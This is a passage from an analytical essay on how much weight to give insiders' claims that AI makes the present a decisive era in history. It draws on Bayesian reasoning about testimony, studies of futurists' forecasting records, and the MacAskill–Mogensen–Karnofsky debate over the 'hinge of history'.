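The result depends on how much more often insiders make the claim when it is true.

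| Hypothetical insiders | Make the claim when it is true | Make the claim when it is false | Chance after hearing the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat discriminating | 90% | 20% | 4.3% |
| Indiscriminate | 90% | 90% | 1.0% |
| Louder about failures | 60% | 90% | 0.7% |

If insiders hype every technology equally, their testimony is worthless as evidence, and the probability stays at the 1% starting point. It falls below 1% only if insiders promote technologies that fail more than those that succeed. They might do this, because a company without sales to point to has to talk about the future instead. Winston's memory of AI researchers making ever larger claims as money got scarcer fits this pattern, but nobody seems to have measured it across many technologies.

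People who argue about a "discount" often measure it from different starting points. Someone whose estimate rises from 1% to 4% has discounted heavily compared with a believer who is 90% sure, but has still become more confident. The result also depends a lot on the starting point. If other evidence had already raised the chance to 20%, the same testimony would raise it to 53%.

Claims from more insiders strengthen the evidence only if the insiders reached their views independently. In the first row of the table, each independent claim multiplies the odds by 4.5, so five of them would raise the probability from 1% to about 95%. If four of the five are just repeating the first, their claims add nothing. Researchers in one field read the same papers and often need the same investors, so agreement among many of them is probably only slightly stronger evidence than one researcher's claim.

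### Why the real numbers are hard to get

To replace the invented percentages, researchers would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a record of what insiders said about each. Goldfarb and Kirsch's 58 innovations were all major, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often insiders make grand claims for minor ones.

The familiar examples are a much worse sample. People remember many of them because they failed, and sometimes few insiders believed the forecast in the first place. Lewis Strauss's prediction that electricity would be "too cheap to meter" appears in nearly every list of failed predictions. But James Ramey, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that "nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously", and the NRC's historian thinks Ramey was probably right.

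Five cases would be too few to show that such claims rarely succeed, even if the cases had been chosen at random. If the true success rate were 45%, five failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20. AI can hardly be counted as a failure any longer, which leaves four. The cases also aren't fully independent. Minsky made hopeful forecasts about AI and wrote the foreword to Drexler's book on nanotechnology, and Kurzweil promoted both technologies, so some of the repeated optimism came from the same people.

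Anyone can choose the reference class to suit the conclusion. Nuclear power, cold fusion and cryptocurrency suggest a low success rate, while railways, electricity and the internet suggest a high one. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) observed that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is possible work this way. Those who think it is list a few old predictions that came true, and those who think it isn't list a few that failed badly.

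Simon and others made some of their forecasts partly to inspire or persuade people, so the failed forecasts are weak evidence of how accurate insiders' private beliefs were.

### The records of long-range forecasters

Muehlhauser hoped to learn how accurate forecasts are at ten years or more. He found only a few systematic checks of large collections of old forecasts and commissioned another, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them. Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others could not be scored because the necessary data no longer existed, and hardly any forecasters had said how confident they were.

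He also found that the studies usually had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation, for judging how hard the predictions were. This gap is serious because a hit rate measures how often predictions came true, but not how often similar things happened that the same people had not predicted, and we need both to know whether their predictions carried any information. Forecasters also often had little reason to be accurate, since nobody had planned to check.

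The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his studies of political and economic forecasts, but the results available in 2005 mostly covered periods of one to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over the longer periods, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from secondhand accounts of the research.

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* is more encouraging. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser also worked, wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb Research collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions, and had contractors score them. The table covers predictions for 30 or more years ahead, and its percentages exclude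 ambiguous ones.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share of difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on a phone screen. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and infers that reasonably thoughtful people can say something useful about the distant future.

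That seems fair for predictions about what will be possible. The results are much weaker evidence about dates, because most of the predictions had none and Arb usually filled in the author's average. The scorers also had to judge in hindsight how difficult each prediction had been. And the three writers neither built nor sold most of what they described, so we can't tell from their record whether insiders are biased.

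Ray Kurzweil is closer to an insider, and his measured accuracy depends heavily on how his predictions are scored. According to Karnofsky, assessors found about as many true as false among his 1999 predictions for 2009, but nearly three times as many false as true among those for 2019. An admirer put his overall accuracy at 86%, but the engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list behind that figure and got 7%.

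Luu started his own review from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and Patrick Dixon scored 10%, the highest of those Luu could score. For comparison, Luu added several people he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and Microsoft's early leaders. The Microsoft leaders' dates were too vague to score, but their general picture was very accurate. The good forecasters had deep knowledge of the subject and learned from their mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. This may mean that insiders forecast better than professional futurists, but Luu admits that picking successful forecasters from memory could easily bias the comparison.

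Karnofsky and Muehlhauser also disagree about Kahn and Wiener's 1967 predictions, about 45% of which came true. Muehlhauser, who examined them in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), thinks they were grossly overconfident, because he reads them as claiming 90 to 95% certainty. Karnofsky accepts the overconfidence but thinks it is compatible with real foresight. Both can be right, because a person whose bold predictions come true half the time is worth listening to, as long as the listener treats what that person calls certain as only possible.

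None of these reviews scored claims about a technology's place in history. The essay *Futurism's Track Record* comes closest, but it reports only its author's impression from reading many old predictions. That impression is that futurists have been much better than educated opinion at judging what would become feasible, but often too early with their dates and no better than anyone else at foreseeing long-term social consequences. If this is right, forecasters are weakest at predicting long-term social consequences, which is what a claim about a decisive era requires.

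### From an important technology to a decisive time

A technology that transforms daily life does not necessarily make its era decisive. Electricity changed daily life almost everywhere, but it is hard to name a decision about it from the 1880s that fixed the course of later centuries. If one company or country had held back, another would have built the power stations.

MacAskill defines the stronger idea by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time rather than investing them for later. He describes two views on which the present could be the most influential time of all. On the first, humanity is passing through a period of unusual danger that it can reduce. On the second, some technology, most likely AI more capable than people, will soon let whoever controls it permanently lock in their values. Both views depend on a powerful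 technology, a lasting outcome, and the ability of people alive now to influence that outcome.

Karnofsky estimated probabilities for similar steps in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He gave about a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate scientific research would arrive by 2100. If it did, he gave at least a 50% chance that ordinary humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and then at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives about 17%, near the bottom of the 15 to 30% he gave for this being the most important century. Because the probabilities multiply, modest reductions at each step produce a large reduction overall, and halving all three would give about 2%.

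MacAskill thinks the starting probability that we live at the decisive moment should be tiny. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a person chosen at random has a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that to 10% would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 10 million. A clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance multiplies the odds of its hypothesis by about three. He compares believing that we live at the decisive moment to dealing a supposedly shuffled pack of cards and finding them in perfect order. It is more likely that nobody shuffled the pack, or in this case that the reasoning went wrong.

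His inductive argument does not depend on any starting probability. People's ability to do good with their resources has grown over time, mainly because they have learned more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, did not know about the danger from asteroids, and accepted slavery as natural. We would rather such a person had left us money than spent it on the causes of the day. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter. Knowledge will presumably keep growing, so people in later centuries should be able to do more good than we can, and the most influential time is probably still ahead.

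MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, where a single group can still affect everyone, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. If output grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He considers these facts good evidence that the most influential people live within the next few thousand years, but weak evidence that they are alive now.

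### Replies from the present

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, identifies a mistake people might make in applying the first argument when they don't know how many people will live. Suppose there is an even chance that the future holds ten million people or a trillion. Dividing a million by the average population, about 500 billion, gives one in 500,000. But the chance of being among the million most influential people is one in ten in the small future and one in a million in the large one. These average about 5%, almost all of which comes from the small future.

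With real numbers, a 10% chance that the present generation is the last gives a starting probability of at least one in 77,000. Raising that to 10% still requires evidence that multiplies the odds by more than 8,000, though this is far less than 10 million. Most of the remaining probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, which are usually the futures that worry people who call our time decisive.

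Mogensen also doubts the inductive argument. It implies that we are more influential than everyone before us, which is the sort of claim MacAskill tells us to distrust. Besides, people in the past shaped everything we can now do. MacAskill can rank them below us only by counting much of that effect as investment, and he doesn't make clear what counts as investment. For example, he treats recruiting more altruists as investment, but lists the chance to shape lasting values in 1600 as a possible exception to the rule that earlier people had less influence.

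Karnofsky's reply shows how much the starting probability depends on the reference class. If he counts the centuries humans have existed and assumes an equally long future, he gets between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. If he allows for billions of years ahead, he gets less than one in ten million. But if we expect humanity to launch a galactic civilisation within the next 100,000 years, that must happen in one of the next thousand centuries, so the chance is about one in 1,000. He accepts that he would still need evidence to raise this probability more than a hundredfold.

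The gap is much smaller for the narrower question of when AI will match human abilities. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy report that considered only how long people had been trying, how much they had invested, and their lack of success so far. Its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. To get from these to his own estimates for 2060 and 2100, Karnofsky needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about seven or eight, which ordinary evidence about a field's progress could do.

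MacAskill has since moved towards this position. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had informally compared forecasting by projecting broad historical trends with forecasting by examining how a particular situation worked. He said people using the second approach had done better on COVID-19, vaccines, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years should bring unusual progress because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

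He wished he had kept a formal record. Without one, his comparison deserves less weight, since it is easier to remember the friends who were right about the pandemic than those who were wrong. He also admitted that superforecasters did not share many of his views. The superforecasters have since moved closer to the AI experts, at least on how important AI will be by 2040.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper MacAskill co-wrote, argues that rapid progress could create a decisive era. If AI compressed a century of technological change into a few years, governments would face many decisions in quick succession, some hard to reverse, about matters such as new weapons and control of resources in space. That would weaken his inductive argument, because later and wiser people could not undo what earlier people had settled. But the paper's case relies on forecasts about both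 AI and politics, and the political forecast has been tested much less.

A striking growth curve is not enough to support a claim that we live in a decisive era. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the American historian Henry Adams, who had no financial interest in coal, extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini think disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on assumptions about history than on technical knowledge, and that people who call the change inevitable have a much heavier burden of proof than those who call it likely. If they are right, an engineer's expertise is very useful for predicting what the next AI system will do, but less useful for judging whether this era is decisive.

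### A large discount or a small one

Someone who wants to discount these claims heavily can start from Karnofsky's concession that people throughout history have said their own cause was hugely important, and most of them must have been wrong. The predictions AI's builders made in 1957 were decades too early, and nuclear forecasters were off by a factor of ten even though the technology worked. Today's most confident forecasters are the heads of AI companies, who also have the most to sell, and most of the LEAP panel expects slower progress. A decisive era also depends on several further claims about politics and the permanence of decisions, which no engineer has a record of predicting. On this view, a person could believe that AI will matter as much as electricity and still see only a few per cent chance that the present is the decisive moment.

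The first reason to discount insiders' claims only slightly is that the record is thin. Muehlhauser found only one period of strong hype about human-level AI, and Karnofsky concludes that this history gives little reason to demand extraordinary evidence from careful forecasts today. More recently, both experts and superforecasters have mostly erred by expecting too little of AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews writes that he once thought acquaintances who staked their careers on AI were making a bad bet, but that it turned out better than he could have imagined. His examples include a co-founder of Anthropic, so they are partly chosen by success, and a career in AI can succeed without the technology deciding the course of history.

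A better argument for a small discount is that it applies only to testimony. A poor record among company founders should remove most of a person's belief in AI's importance if that belief rests on what founders say, but it should barely change a belief based on results outsiders can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So part of the disagreement is about how far checkable results already support a claim about an era, and how much of the claim still rests on the word of people who want it to be true.

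The other facts in dispute are mostly about what happens outside the laboratory. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky says this makes him sceptical of the earliest dates for transformative AI. Projecting the much longer history of accelerating growth gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but that projection may be wrong. If AI systems were doing most research by 2035 and growth in the leading economies had barely changed, the people who wanted a large discount would look right, for the same reason they were right about reactors. If growth had sharply accelerated, they would have been wrong about the technology's importance, and the dispute would then be about whether anything decided in those years was irreversible.
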